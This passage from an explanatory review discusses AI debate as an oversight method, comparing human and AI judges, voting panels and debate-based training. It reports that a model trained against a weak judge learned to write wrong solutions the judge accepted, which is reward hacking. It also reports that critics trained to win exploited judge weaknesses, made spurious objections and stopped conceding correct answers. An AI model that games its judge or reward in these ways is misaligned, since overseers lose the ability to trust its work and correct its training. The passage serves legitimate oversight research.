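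Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts from people who were at least 75% sure. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, though this would mean discarding many others. It would work badly if skilled debaters learned to make judges confident and wrong, as consultants sometimes did in the COVID-19 study.

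Voting among AI judges does not correct errors that the judges share. Increasing a panel from three models to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of the same model reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to adopt the majority view, right or wrong, and a lone copy with the right answer gave way more often than one with the wrong answer. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas.

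### When AI judges benefit

People cannot read every debate needed to train a large AI model, so other AI systems would do much of the judging. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other leading models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 and these three models often had the right answer before the debate, which limited how much debate could help. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged about as accurately as people did, and more accurately when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of a human participant.

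Elasky and colleagues give the most specific account of when debate works. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution, and another criticised or agreed with it. In three pairings, the judge was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones after debate than after consultancy, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score. In the other two, debate made no difference.

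In the five pairings, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it. When there was no critic, one of the unsuccessful judges, a small OpenAI model, worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, so a rebuttal can make a judge less likely to check the solution itself. With so few pairings, it is a promising hypothesis rather than an established rule that these two conditions explain when a critic helps. In a later update that added maths problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*) report that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

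Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the first criticism reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Similarly, when people argued with an AI about conspiracy theories, the first tailored message had most of the effect of the whole conversation.

### Training AI systems to debate

All the experiments so far used debate to help a judge, but the original proposal was to use it to train AI systems. Even if honesty is the best way to win a debate, it is an open question whether systems trained this way would learn to be honest.

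The earlier self-play experiments suggested that training debaters to win can also make the judge more accurate. An AI judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with less trained ones, even though the training didn't aim to improve the judge's accuracy. Training consultants to be more convincing did not make the judge more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model to solve maths problems. The judge was a weaker model that never saw the correct answers. In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its reward. At first the model got better at maths. It then learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted (known as reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

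In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for actually correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Its greater benefit was stability, because on questions without known answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and would not know when to stop training.

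The critic did not become honest, however. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for getting them rejected, and by the end it rarely conceded. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues had to restrict it to between 50 and 150 words, and they think players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A strict word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

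In a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, solutions became more accurate, but the critic also exploited the judge more because it learned to make spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already tell which solutions were right, so there was little left to learn honestly.

These results support a narrower version of the original argument. Even a dishonest adversary can keep a solver accurate if the judge can see through most of the adversary's objections. The results do not show that training leads both sides to tell the truth, as Irving and colleagues hoped. Maths also favours debate, since a specific error either exists or does not. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions of value.

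### Paid judges and the public

The judges in these experiments differed from a public audience in ways that affect which results apply when debate is used to inform the public rather than to train AI.

The judges in these studies read both sides of each debate. In the detective study, they could not give a verdict until they had spent a minimum time on every turn, and they earned a bonus for being right. In the COVID-19 study, they spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Few people would spend that long on a post on X, so even a large gain among those who read a whole debate would barely improve the public's accuracy.

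Results from debate experiments also don't apply directly to people who see only half of a public debate. Someone who watches a clip of their own side's best argument is like a judge with one consultant, and consultancy did not improve accuracy in either human study. The benefit that seems most likely to carry over is the protection of correct beliefs, but only where the opposing case appears beside the claim. A Community Note meets that condition better than a long debate that people have to seek out. It is encouraging that one criticism accounts for most of the effect, although that finding comes from AI judges.

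Judges in the COVID-19 study heard two copies of the same model debate, so they had no reason to trust one debater more than the other. On social media, people choose their sources, and distrust of a source can weaken its rebuttals. Mainstream and sceptical judges improved equally with anonymous debaters, but they might not have if one debater had spoken for a health agency and the other for its critics.

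Developers can also choose their judges by testing people on questions with known answers and keeping those who answer accurately. They can combine the judges' votes and set aside verdicts given with little confidence. None of this is possible with voters, so a method could work well for supervision and still do little to improve public opinion.

The paid judge's task is harder in one respect, though. A member of the public hears arguments from many speakers, most of whom know little about that person's weaknesses, while a judge used for training faces an opponent that adapts to the judge's verdicts over thousands of debates. When the judge makes an error, the AI can learn a strategy it will use again, whereas the same error would leave a reader with one mistaken belief. Judges may also tire, as people may have done during the month of AI fact-checks, and a judge who grew careless would pass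 the resulting mistakes on to the system in training.
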